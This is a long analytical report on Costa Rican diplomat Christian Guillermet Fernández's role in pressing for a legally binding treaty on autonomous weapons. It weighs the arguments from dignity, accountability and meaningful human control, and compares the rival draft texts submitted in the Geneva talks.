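# Christian Guillermet Fernández's case for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons

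## Who is Christian Guillermet Fernández, and what has he said about autonomous weapons?

Christian Guillermet Fernández (born November 1963) is a Costa Rican diplomat. In February 2023, as vice minister for multilateral affairs, he helped convene a conference at which 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty or protocol that the states that join it must follow. Later that year he became Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, where governments have discussed these weapons since 2014.

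His published statements on autonomous weapons amount to two quoted sentences, a paraphrase, and some conference papers with his name on them. Most of the reasoning for the treaty he promoted comes from texts that Costa Rica signed or that groups of states issued together. A joint text contains what every signing government could accept, which may be more or less than any one of their diplomats believes, so the source of each statement matters throughout this report.

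### The weapons

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human action. Docherty (2023), speaking for Human Rights Watch at the Costa Rican conference, defined them in nearly the same way, by their reliance on "sensor processing rather than human inputs". UN documents usually call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

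One example is the loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area, then strikes an object or a person below. For now a human operator chooses the target in most cases, as Spoljaric (2023), the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explained in a speech in Luxembourg, but some militaries and manufacturers have said they intend to let such weapons strike autonomously. An operator would then send the weapon to an area, and it would attack whatever its sensors matched to a stored description of a target. Both versions could have the same airframe and warhead, so an inspector looking at the hardware might not be able to tell them apart. Spoljaric warned that a software update or a change in doctrine could turn many of today's remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones.

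She compared autonomous weapons to anti-personnel landmines, which states banned by treaty in 1997. Whoever lays a mine does not choose who will set it off or when. With a mobile autonomous weapon, the user may not know exactly where it will strike either.

It is less clear how widely such weapons are already used. *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (The Tico Times, 2023) reports that when the Costa Rican conference met, the UN had documented only one case, the use in Libya in 2020 of Turkish drones with "a fairly significant autonomy capacity". That phrase doesn't specify how much the drones did by themselves.

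### Geneva and New York

States have mostly debated these weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Since 2017 they have met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which, despite its name, consists of government delegations. The group's current mandate, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, is to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The delegations may agree on what an instrument could contain, but they are not negotiating a treaty, and turning those elements into law would require a further decision by the CCW's members.

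Under the consensus rule, a single state party can block any such decision. In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, published by Just Security, Docherty and her colleague Mary Wareham blamed this rule for most of the lack of progress. They wrote that a handful of major military powers, especially Russia, had repeatedly blocked a move to negotiations since 2021. Both work for Human Rights Watch, a founder of the campaign for a treaty, so they are not neutral about the forum, but they describe the rule accurately.

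The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in New York, deals with disarmament and international security. It decides by majority vote, so no single state can veto a resolution there. All UN members have a seat, including those that never joined the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2024), an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, welcomed talks under the Assembly partly because these states can take part. This matters in practice for Costa Rica's neighbours, since several in the Caribbean are outside the convention. The weakness of working through the Assembly is that a majority can adopt a text over the objections of the main military powers but cannot make them join a treaty. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, came out of this committee at the end of 2023, some months after the Costa Rican conference.

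### An official with a human rights background

Guillermet studied law and international relations. UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2023) outlines his career, which began in human rights. He worked for Costa Rica's Ombudsman, then a new office, from 1993 to 1998, and joined the foreign service in 1998. From 2006 to 2008 he worked with the UN human rights office in Geneva and Santiago. In 2008 and 2009 he was deputy head of Costa Rica's mission in New York and its political coordinator while the country sat on the Security Council. From 2010 to 2015 he was deputy head of the Geneva mission, so he was posted there when the CCW states opened their talks on autonomous weapons.

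He also chaired the first three sessions of the UN's open-ended working group on the right to peace, according to Eruditio's *Christian Guillermet-Fernández*. "Open-ended" means that any member state may take part, and the chair of such a group spends much of the time looking for wording that governments with opposed views can accept. This was useful preparation for persuading some thirty foreign ministries to support a one-page text on weapons.

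In February 2023, Guillermet Fernández was Deputy Minister of Multilateral Affairs, a post he held from April 2020 to June 2023, according to the UN's biography. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* calls him vice minister of multilateral affairs, which is the same post, since both titles translate the Spanish *viceministro*. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, captioned a photograph of him "Vice-Director General for Foreign Policy", but he was Deputy Director General of Foreign Policy in 2015 and 2016. The institute probably copied an old biography, since Eruditio's page gives the same outdated title.

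He served as vice minister under two governments. Rodrigo Chaves came to power in 2022 and removed several diplomats whom the previous administration had appointed, according to El Financiero's *Rodrigo Chaves criticó el 'botín político' con las embajadas*. Guillermet stayed, and the conference on autonomous weapons took place under Chaves.

### The Belén conference

Costa Rica abolished its army after the civil war of 1948 and has made disarmament a speciality of its foreign policy. Zamora Zumbado (2025), in *La promoción del desarme por Costa Rica*, describes this as niche diplomacy, in which a small state with no military weight concentrates on one subject where its history gives it moral authority, and so gains a hearing at the UN that its size would not earn. She cites Costa Rica's part in drafting the Arms Trade Treaty and in the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, and notes its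 habit of offering to host conferences. She is a Costa Rican diplomat, so readers may want to discount her praise a little, but the habit of hosting is real and the 2023 conference fits it.

Support for a treaty was already growing. In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly. In February 2023, the Stop Killer Robots campaign held a global meeting in Costa Rica. Soon afterwards, on 23 and 24 February, the Costa Rican government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held the first regional meeting of governments on the subject at Ribera de Belén, near San José.

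Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that 29 Latin American and Caribbean states attended, while 33 endorsed the final text, so a few seem to have endorsed it without taking part. Thirteen countries from other regions sent observers, including the United States and Russia, which Docherty and Wareham list with India as the most consistent opponents of a new treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke by video, and Spoljaric addressed the meeting for the ICRC.

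The outcome was the Belén Communiqué, in which the 33 states pledged to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" containing both prohibitions and regulations. They tied this to keeping meaningful human control, which means that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to make the judgments that law and ethics demand.

The states promised to promote a negotiation, which is less than opening one. Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, acknowledges in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) that they set no specific roadmap. They mentioned the CCW and "other multilateral fora" without choosing a forum. The communiqué is also a non-binding political declaration, the kind of instrument its signatories wanted to go beyond. Article 36 still valued it because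 it made political work outside the CCW look normal and drew in Caribbean governments that are not parties to the convention.

Guillermet acted as a convener here. A photograph published with Docherty and Wareham's article shows him and Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in New York, presenting the newly adopted text. Two months later, Spoljaric commended him by name "on Costa Rica's convening role". The wording belongs to the states that endorsed it, and neither the photograph nor the praise shows that he wrote it.

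### His own statements

He spoke most directly in February 2023, just before the Belén conference, at the closing session of the Stop Killer Robots meeting. He was addressing 68 campaigners from 29 countries, who had spent the meeting on what they call digital dehumanization, the reduction of people to data points on which machines then act. "We want to move forward with this important issue and right now," he told them, adding, "We cannot wait any longer." Human Rights Watch, which printed the quotation, also reports in its own words that he expressed his government's strong desire to adopt a legally binding instrument.

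The quoted sentences are about timing. In them, Guillermet Fernández does not argue against letting machines choose whom to kill, or that a treaty would work better than a code of conduct, and with this audience he hardly needed to. His words matter because he was a serving vice minister whose government then hosted a conference on the subject within the month.

On 25 and 26 April 2023, Guillermet attended the Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Conference, which the Luxembourg Directorate of Defence hosted for officials, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. Some speakers were more interested in how armies should use autonomy than in restricting it. According to Article 36's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference 2023*, Guillermet stressed that a treaty would require a strong consensus on "human control". Only the words "human control" are in quotation marks in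 the source.

The meaning of "consensus" matters here, but the report is too brief to settle it, and the word may not even be his. He could have meant broad agreement about what human control consists of. Without that, states might sign a treaty and then interpret its central term to suit their own weapons. Or he could have meant agreement among all the states concerned, which is closer to how the CCW works and would give the reluctant powers considerable influence. The first reading fits better with Belén, where Costa Rica and its neighbours had just endorsed human control as a shared standard while leaving other forums open. On either reading, he was describing a condition that had still to be met, and the tone is more cautious than in February.

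After June 2023, any statements he made were in his role as an ambassador. He presented his credentials in Geneva that September. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2023) shows that in November he headed Costa Rica's three-person delegation to the annual meeting of CCW states, but it does not record any arguments he made there.

Guillermet co-moderated the fourth panel at the April 2024 Vienna conference, which Austria organised, with Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director for disarmament. The panel discussed how the handling of autonomous weapons will shape future relations between people and technology, and its speakers included the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne. Because Guillermet was moderating, the panellists' arguments cannot be counted as his. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous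 Weapon Systems* lists no statement by him. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, represented the country on the opening high-level panel.

Costa Rica continued to speak about autonomous weapons in several forums, but not all of its statements can be attributed to Guillermet. The UN's log of the *2024 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2024) lists Costa Rica as speaking for two minutes and 41 seconds on 28 August, without a speaker's name. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States* opens by thanking Costa Rica for inviting the campaign to address the council. In the First Committee, Chan spoke for Costa Rica, giving the statement on conventional weapons of 23 October 2025 (Chan-Valverde, 2025, *First Committee, Conventional Weapons*). This follows from the division of work between the country's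 two missions, since the committee sits in New York and Guillermet was posted to Geneva.

He no longer holds that posting. At the end of May 2026 the new president, Laura Fernández, named her predecessor's security minister, Mario Zamora Cordero, to Geneva. She sent the businessman Boris Marchegiani to the New York mission that Chan had led, and André to the Organization of American States. El Financiero described the appointments as political, and the president defended them as exceptions to a rule of using career diplomats. UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2026) reports that Zamora presented his credentials in August, but does not mention Guillermet's next post. The handover came about three months before the Review Conference, where the expert group was due to report.

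## What is the objection to letting a machine decide whom to attack?

Guillermet's recorded words contain none of the argument against these weapons except his Luxembourg remark on human control. The Belén Communiqué makes most of the argument in one sentence. In the English version, printed in the UN Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons (United Nations, 2024), the 33 states called it "paramount" to maintain meaningful human control in order to prevent "further dehumanization of warfare" and ensure "individual accountability and State responsibility".

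In that sentence, human control is a means to two ends, the dignity of the person who dies and the accountability of whoever should answer for the death. Further down, the states also gave compliance with international law as a reason for a treaty. Compliance depends on human control too, because someone has to be in a position to obey the law.

In a hypothetical case, an army releases a loitering weapon over a farming district for six hours, set to attack pickup trucks that have a heavy gun mounted on the back. In the fourth hour, a farmer drives down the road with three relatives in the cab and a length of irrigation pipe on a frame behind them. The sensor data match the target profile, and the weapon dives and kills all four people. Nobody in the army had seen the truck, and the soldier who launched the weapon had done nothing since.

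### Killing by profile

Costa Rica made the dignity argument most plainly in its own submission to the Secretary-General's report, dated 24 May 2024. It wrote that handing life-and-death decisions to these weapons is unacceptable because this "reduces human beings to mere data points". Fiji used almost the same words. The communiqué does not use the word "dignity" and mentions "dehumanization" without explaining it. Some speakers at Belén were more explicit. The Philippine delegation, a guest from outside the region, spoke of "the inviolability of the dignity of man", according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*. The Tico Times reported that Spoljaric asked whether anyone could tolerate "automatic calculations" in place of conscious decisions about human life.

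The objection is roughly that killing someone is so grave that a person should first consider that individual and judge that there is sufficient reason to do it. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile, so after launch no person considers the individuals it attacks. On this view, someone killed for matching a pattern is wronged even if the attack was lawful.

The last step makes this different from a complaint about accuracy. The farmer's death was a mistake, and a better sensor might have prevented it. But on the dignity argument, the army would also have wronged a truckload of enemy gunners. This helps explain why Docherty (2023), in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, treated weapons that target people as a separate problem from weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots likewise wants to ban both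 systems that target people and systems that nobody can properly control. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that anyone who designs a machine to target people has in effect "pre-authorized" the moral judgement to kill them before knowing who they will be.

The obvious objection is that shells and mines do not weigh lives either. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and may never learn who was standing there. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons pose no special threat to dignity, since their victims are no worse off in this respect than the victims of other weapons. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviewed the debate in 2019 and concluded that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do so too, and that opponents would be wiser not to rely on dignity alone.

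The best reply concerns who decides and when, not what the victim experiences. An officer who fires a shell decides to hit a particular crossroads at a particular time, on some evidence about who is there, and could decide not to. The evidence may be thin and the decision callous, but the officer has still made a decision about that attack. With the loitering weapon, the officer decides on a category of target and finds out later, if ever, who fell into it.

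This doesn't work as well for mines, because whoever lays a mine also decides in advance. Many states banned anti-personnel mines, so the comparison hardly shows that autonomous weapons are acceptable. But they banned them mainly because mines went on maiming civilians for decades after wars ended, which is a different reason. The contrast with artillery is also a matter of degree, since a barrage that covers a square kilometre for an afternoon is not so different from a six-hour patrol. The dignity argument gives a reason to oppose machines that hunt people, but someone who accepts artillery can consistently find it weak. It gives almost no reason to oppose a system that shoots down missiles. Several states told the Secretary-General that some automatic air defences have operated for decades without legal controversy, according to the United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales*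 (2024), the Spanish edition of the same report.

Opponents can also ground the ethical objection in the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of international humanitarian law under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no specific rule exists. The states at Belén used both phrases when they called for new prohibitions. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Wareham (2025) argued that autonomous weapons threaten both humanity and public conscience, and that the clause creates a legal duty to take ethics into account. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, which adds to the need for a treaty.

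Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reported that the ICRC, in a joint appeal with the UN in August 2026, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". The appeal is some evidence about public conscience, but it does not answer Birnbacher's argument.

### Would autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, because they don't get angry or tired and need not shoot first to save themselves. In 2018 the United States gave the expert group in Geneva a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy, such as munitions that deactivate themselves and sensors that help to detect civilians. Opponents of autonomous weapons should take this argument seriously, because an artillery officer with an hour-old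 report might have shelled the farmer's road and killed more people than the loitering weapon did. A good overhead camera can help to tell a pipe from a gun barrel, and an unmanned aircraft can wait before firing. If autonomous weapons halved civilian deaths, anyone who insisted on human judgement would have to justify the extra deaths.

Costa Rica argued in 2024 that these systems have a "limited ability to make context-specific decisions, as humans would". Even China, which wants agreed definitions before any negotiation, wrote the same month that it was uncertain whether existing law was adequate, and gave as an example the question of whether such systems can discriminate and make proportional decisions on a battlefield. But Costa Rica's claim was about the technology at that date, and AI has improved a great deal since. The case for a treaty would weaken as the machines improved if it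 rested only on their incompetence.

Much of the promised benefit of autonomous weapons comes from better sensors and more precise warheads, which a human operator can have too. So the fair way to judge autonomy itself is to compare the autonomous weapon with a soldier who sees the same picture and has to approve the strike. That soldier might well have spared the farmer. This comparison doesn't apply when jamming cuts the soldier's link to the weapon, because the army must then choose between an autonomous strike, a cruder weapon and no strike. The humanitarian case for autonomy is strongest in that situation, but only if the army would otherwise have used the cruder weapon.

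An average error rate would not be enough to justify letting a machine decide either, because some groups suffer more errors than others. In a district where the militia and the farmers buy the same make of truck, the farmers suffer nearly all the mistakes. Costa Rica wanted transparency partly to counteract biases against "historically vulnerable populations". Canada, which is much less committed to a treaty, also named unintended bias as a primary concern.

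### Who answers for the deaths?

In its submission, Costa Rica warned that unclear responsibility for what autonomous weapons do could "facilitate impunity". Cuba went further and wrote that the nature of these weapons makes it difficult or impossible to hold a state or an individual responsible. Both were describing the accountability gap, in which a machine causes an unlawful death and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

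The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He worked by elimination:

1. A war is just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it learns and acts in ways they could not foresee.
3. The commander cannot, since the machine chose the target and the commander could not predict the choice.
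4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.
5. So nobody can, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Defenders of existing law reply that the commander and the state are still responsible. In the farmer's case this is largely right. The commander chose the district, the six hours and the profile. International humanitarian law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military, and a commander who launched the weapon knowing that farmers there drove similar trucks has failed in that duty. The state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can prove a crime, so Cuba's claim about states looks too strong, at least when everyone knows who launched the weapon. Sparrow was writing about machines that learn and act on something like reasons of their own. A weapon that matches shapes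 to a stored profile is much simpler, so it is easier to blame the person who set the profile.

Individual guilt is harder to establish, because prosecutors of war crimes generally have to prove intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. If the commander had good test results and reliable reports that civilians had left the district, then perhaps no one is guilty of a crime, though four people are dead and the state owes compensation. But the same is true when a pilot bombs the wrong house after an honest and reasonable mistake. Ordinary war already fails to meet the standard in Sparrow's opening premise, so either most wars are unjust on this ground or the premise is too strict.

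The remaining gap is mostly a problem of evidence. To tell an honest accident from negligence, investigators need to know why the weapon struck. They may find that the manufacturer trained the software, a contractor updated it, an intelligence unit wrote the profile and a lieutenant pressed the button. If nobody can reconstruct how the system came to classify the pipe as a gun, each of them can blame the others. To address this, Costa Rica wants mechanisms that make a system's actions "traceable and attributable to human decision makers", a more modest and more useful request than Cuba's.

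Costa Rica also had a regional worry, writing that drug traffickers could use such weapons to guard shipments, hold territory or attack the police, and that hackers could change a weapon's targets. After such an attack, it might really be unknown who launched it, and Cuba's point would be stronger. It is less clear that a treaty between states would help, since traffickers will not sign it. Controls on transfers might still stop them from getting some of the weapons.

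Costa Rica also joined 13 other states in a submission asking that a human user be "legally and morally responsible for the effects of an attack". A treaty could impose this responsibility, but it would be fair only if the user had real control over the weapon. If a lieutenant could neither understand nor stop the weapon, holding him responsible would make him a scapegoat for the army.

### What human control requires

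Costa Rica called meaningful human control the "central pillar" of its position. The argument starts from the law, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These judgements must be made for each attack, and the right answer can change as people move around. A commander can make them only with a fair idea of what the weapon will hit, where and when. So if a weapon's users cannot foresee, limit or stop its attacks, they cannot be sure of obeying the law even when they want to.

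Costa Rica began its submission by supporting an instrument "to prohibit autonomous weapons systems", but it wants a complete ban only on systems whose critical functions lack meaningful human control, including those whose functions people cannot predict, explain, anticipate, understand or track. It wants rules for the others. Users should be able to adjust the targets, deactivate the system and restrict its autonomy, and rules on targets should take account of time and place. The states that wrote to the Secretary-General listed similar elements, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use.

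In the farmer's case these limits would have done different amounts of good:

- **Target type.** Had the army restricted the weapon to tanks or radars, which farmers don't drive, the truck would probably have been safe.
- **Area.** A stretch of front line with no civilians in it would also have protected the family, if the reports about it were right.
- **Duration.** The commander's knowledge of the road was going stale from the moment of launch. With a limit of twenty minutes, the weapon would have been gone hours before the truck appeared.
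- **Number of attacks.** A limit of one strike would not have saved this family, but it might have saved the next.
- **Ability to stop.** An operator with a live picture and enough time might have recognised the pipe.

The governments that resist such rules are right that they would have military drawbacks. A weapon that may attack only tanks could not be used against fighters in pickup trucks, and a live picture needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

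*CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that Costa Rica had also delivered a joint statement for a larger group at the annual CCW meeting in November 2023. The group consisted of CCW members among the 36 signatories of the Belén Communiqué or a similar Ibero-American text. It defended an approach that "preserves the criteria of predictability, proportionality and explainability" and strengthens obligations under humanitarian and human rights law. Predictability concerns what users can foresee before an attack, and explainability concerns what investigators can reconstruct after it. Proportionality fits awkwardly with the other two because it is a duty of the attacker, not a property of a machine. The group may have meant that a weapon must allow its user to assess proportionality.

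Varella and Acheson attribute the statement to the country without naming the speaker. It could have been any of three people on the United Nations list of participants: Guillermet, his deputy Shara Duncan Villalobos, or the minister counsellor Paula Peraza Aguilar. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) lists no working paper from the 36 states that might have identified the speaker. Delegations were speaking in informal mode because Russia had objected to the usual role of observers, which may be why the record is so thin.

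### Is "meaningful human control" too vague?

Critics say that "meaningful" can mean almost anything. Some of those who wrote to the Secretary-General thought the concept unhelpful and doubted that any single standard could cover every weapon. Canada wrote instead of "an appropriate level of human involvement", which is no clearer. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had admitted part of the problem at a Geneva session in 2023, when it said that elements such as predictability and traceability needed more work, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1*.

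Military lawyers apply vague standards such as "proportionality" and "feasible precautions" every day, so vagueness alone doesn't disqualify a legal standard. But they have decades of manuals and training, and some case law, to guide them. A new treaty would start with none of that, and a government could sign it, fly the six-hour patrol and call it controlled. The concrete limits on target, area and time would make better law than the phrase they are meant to explain, although Costa Rica put no numbers on any of them.

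In the UN's English translation of the submission, it must be possible "to understand and explain the system's functioning". The Spanish original, which the UN printed in *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales*, requires the system itself to understand and explain how it works. This was probably a drafting slip, but the two requirements are very different, because a machine can produce a fluent but false account of its own behaviour.

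A more practical criticism is that a person at the controls may defer to the machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British military inquiry. If the loitering weapon has an operator who gets forty alerts an hour from a machine that is nearly always right, and who only has to press an approve button, he will probably approve the strike on the farmer's truck and be responsible for a decision he barely made. Several states told the Secretary-General that such nominal human input is not enough.

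Limits that a commander sets before launch work better here because they don't depend on a tired operator's attention at the critical moment. But they do little to protect dignity. If the commander confines the weapon to tanks, on one stretch of front, for twenty minutes, the farmer lives and the commander can fairly answer for whatever goes wrong, yet the tank crew still die without anyone having considered them.

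Governments and campaigners disagree about whether that matters. In *Machines should not decide on life and death*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX objected to changes in a negotiating text. The drafters had removed a general prohibition on using systems without meaningful human control, and had tied the remaining provisions more closely to compliance with international humanitarian law. PAX answered that autonomy raises "much bigger questions" than compliance. The changes make little difference to a government that only wants existing law obeyed, but they leave hardly any room for Costa Rica's objection to treating people as data points.

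## Why a treaty, when voluntary rules are easier to agree?

A government could accept every argument so far and still prefer a code of conduct. Codes need no ratification, and military powers sometimes sign them. Costa Rica also supports some voluntary commitments. In *First Committee General Debate*, Chan-Valverde (2025) called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and urged every state to endorse a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. Costa Rica was about to host a conference on that declaration.

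Guillermet does not discuss the choice between a treaty and voluntary rules in his statements. The Red Cross and campaigners give most of the reasons for preferring a treaty, and the best evidence comes from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

### What a treaty adds

American policy on landmines shows how a voluntary promise can lapse. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. In 2014 President Obama adopted a policy of giving them up outside the Korean peninsula. The Trump administration cancelled that policy in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, then approved sending such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Each change needed only a decision by the executive. A treaty also binds a state's later governments, unless they formally withdraw.

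Joining a treaty usually means changing domestic law. The mine ban treaty requires its members to punish violations, so a prosecutor in a member state can charge an officer who breaks the ban, which a political declaration would not make possible.

A treaty can also settle what counts as a breach, whereas under a declaration each government decides whether its own weapon is covered. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* notes that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and argues that binding rules would bring "legal certainty and stability". Clear rules would also spare manufacturers expensive redesigns, according to the ICRC's *Una oportunidad única para prevenir el desarrollo de armas autónomas inaceptables*. But a treaty provides that certainty only if its terms are precise, which is why Guillermet's Luxembourg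 remark about consensus on human control matters.

### The voluntary measures on offer

The 11 guiding principles of 2019 have the widest support, since the CCW's members, including Russia, China and the United States, endorsed them by consensus. Under them, states should keep humans responsible for the use of weapons, review new weapons for legality, and guard against hacking and theft. States in the Geneva talks still agree on these principles in 2026. But the principles do not prohibit any particular autonomous weapon, so a government can endorse all 11 and still build any such weapon it considers lawful.

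On 16 February 2023, a week before the Belén conference, the United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The declaration covers military AI in general and calls for measures such as senior-level review, auditable systems and safeguards against unintended behaviour. In written answers to Breaking Defense, the State Department called its contents "non-legally binding guidelines" and said the United States had committed to all of them. By late 2024, more than fifty states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

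The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea convened in The Hague. The summit texts call for governments to write national strategies and keep people responsible for what military AI does. About sixty states endorsed the first text, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and China and the United States did not. So voluntary rules are not always easier to agree, even when they require very little of the states that sign them.

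A dispute in Geneva in May 2023 showed how much the legal form of a rule matters. The chair of the expert group had proposed that autonomous weapons be sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. According to Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, the United States and Britain were among the states that resisted this most, although both had adopted similar principles for their own forces. They objected that the requirements had no basis in humanitarian law. Austria and Mexico replied that the CCW exists to develop that law. The United States and Britain may have worried about how others would interpret the words, but they plainly thought an international standard would constrain them more than their own policies did.

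Campaigners question powerful states' motives. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) accuses these states of using non-binding principles to "distract the international community". The US State Department maintained that its proposals could be an intermediate step towards a treaty. After interviewing diplomats from every UN region, Blanchard and Goussac concluded in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that governments privately see the choice as less binary than the public debate suggests. Costa Rica's own practice on explosive weapons supports this conclusion. Voluntary principles do little to weaken the case for a treaty unless governments treat them as a reason to go no further.

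### The protocol that Costa Rica helped to propose

In March 2022 Costa Rica and nine co-sponsors asked for negotiations on a new CCW protocol. Anand and Puscas (2023) record in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that Costa Rica and seven other states had a draft by July. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists 14 sponsors for the group's 2023 paper, WP.6. Guillermet was vice minister throughout, but the sponsors are states, and nothing on record shows who did the drafting.

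The 2023 paper grew out of *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), sponsored by Argentina and ten other states, including Costa Rica, all of which also backed the 2023 paper. The 2022 draft defines autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in "selecting, targeting, and engaging to apply force without human intervention". It defines meaningful human control as enough human judgement to preserve responsibility, and it requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon and to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation. The loitering weapon that killed the farmer would probably fail the supervision requirement, since nobody was watching it. A weapon that keeps searching for targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link might also fail.

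The draft takes a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The prohibition covers development, possession and transfer as well as use, so a state could not stockpile a banned weapon even if it promised never to use it. But read literally, the draft bans a weapon only if its autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control *and* its use does not comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. A government could therefore defend a weapon designed to attack without meaningful human control by arguing that its use complies with both the law and public conscience. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and "or" would have suited their purpose better than "and".

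China also favours two tiers, but according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, its 2022 proposal would ban only weapons that have five traits at once, including indiscriminate effects and being impossible to stop, so a weapon that could be switched off would fall outside the ban even if its effects were indiscriminate. Broad support for "the two-tier approach" is therefore weak evidence of agreement until governments specify which weapons they would ban.

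The 2022 draft also has no separate ban on weapons that target people, although the ICRC wants one. This omission is surprising for Costa Rica, because its objection to reducing human beings to data points applies most strongly to these weapons. The clause on public conscience might cover them, but a government that wanted to build such weapons would dispute that.

States would have to keep human control over the weapons that remain lawful throughout their life cycle, avoid data that amplify social biases, and keep registers that let investigators trace responsibility through both the chain of command and the manufacturer. They would also have to review new and modified weapons, including any whose effects change because the system continues to learn. The last duty is demanding because a system that learns in the field may need another review after deployment.

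The compliance provisions are modest. Each state would pass laws to prevent and suppress violations, report every year and attend an annual conference, but nobody would have the power to carry out inspections. A technical annex could be updated as the technology changed.

### The rival paper

In March 2023 the United States and its allies submitted a competing text, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (Australia and five other states, 2023), numbered WP.4. Poland joined the sponsors of a later revision. The definition in the draft articles is close to that in the 2022 draft protocol, but it refers to intervention by "an operator" instead of "human intervention". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reads this as leaving room for operators that are not human. That reading seems strained, because the draft articles also require a responsible chain of human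 command, but a treaty drafter would still do well to write "human operator".

The prohibitions differ more. The American-backed text would ban weapons designed to attack civilians, or to carry out attacks that "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm. A weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would pass that test, though it would still have to meet a more general requirement that users can anticipate and control its effects as far as the law requires.

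WP.4 is better on practical precautions, though. It lists self-destruct mechanisms, measures to counter operators' tendency to trust the machine, and limits on target types, duration, area and scale. The 2022 protocol draft covers nearly all of these only through the phrase "meaningful human control". But WP.4 offers its precautions as examples of what states should consider, and its final article provides that the text does not create "any legal obligation". An army that considered a time limit and then let a weapon operate for six hours anyway would not violate it. The obvious treaty would combine WP.4's precautions with the protocol's legal force.

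### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty argue that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and the ICRC (2025) agrees, describing that law as technology-neutral. An attack on civilians is illegal whether a soldier or the weapon itself selects the target. The core rules are also customary law, which binds every state, while a new treaty would bind only the states that joined. A treaty might even do harm if states outside it began to argue that restrictions on autonomous weapons were special obligations they had declined to accept.

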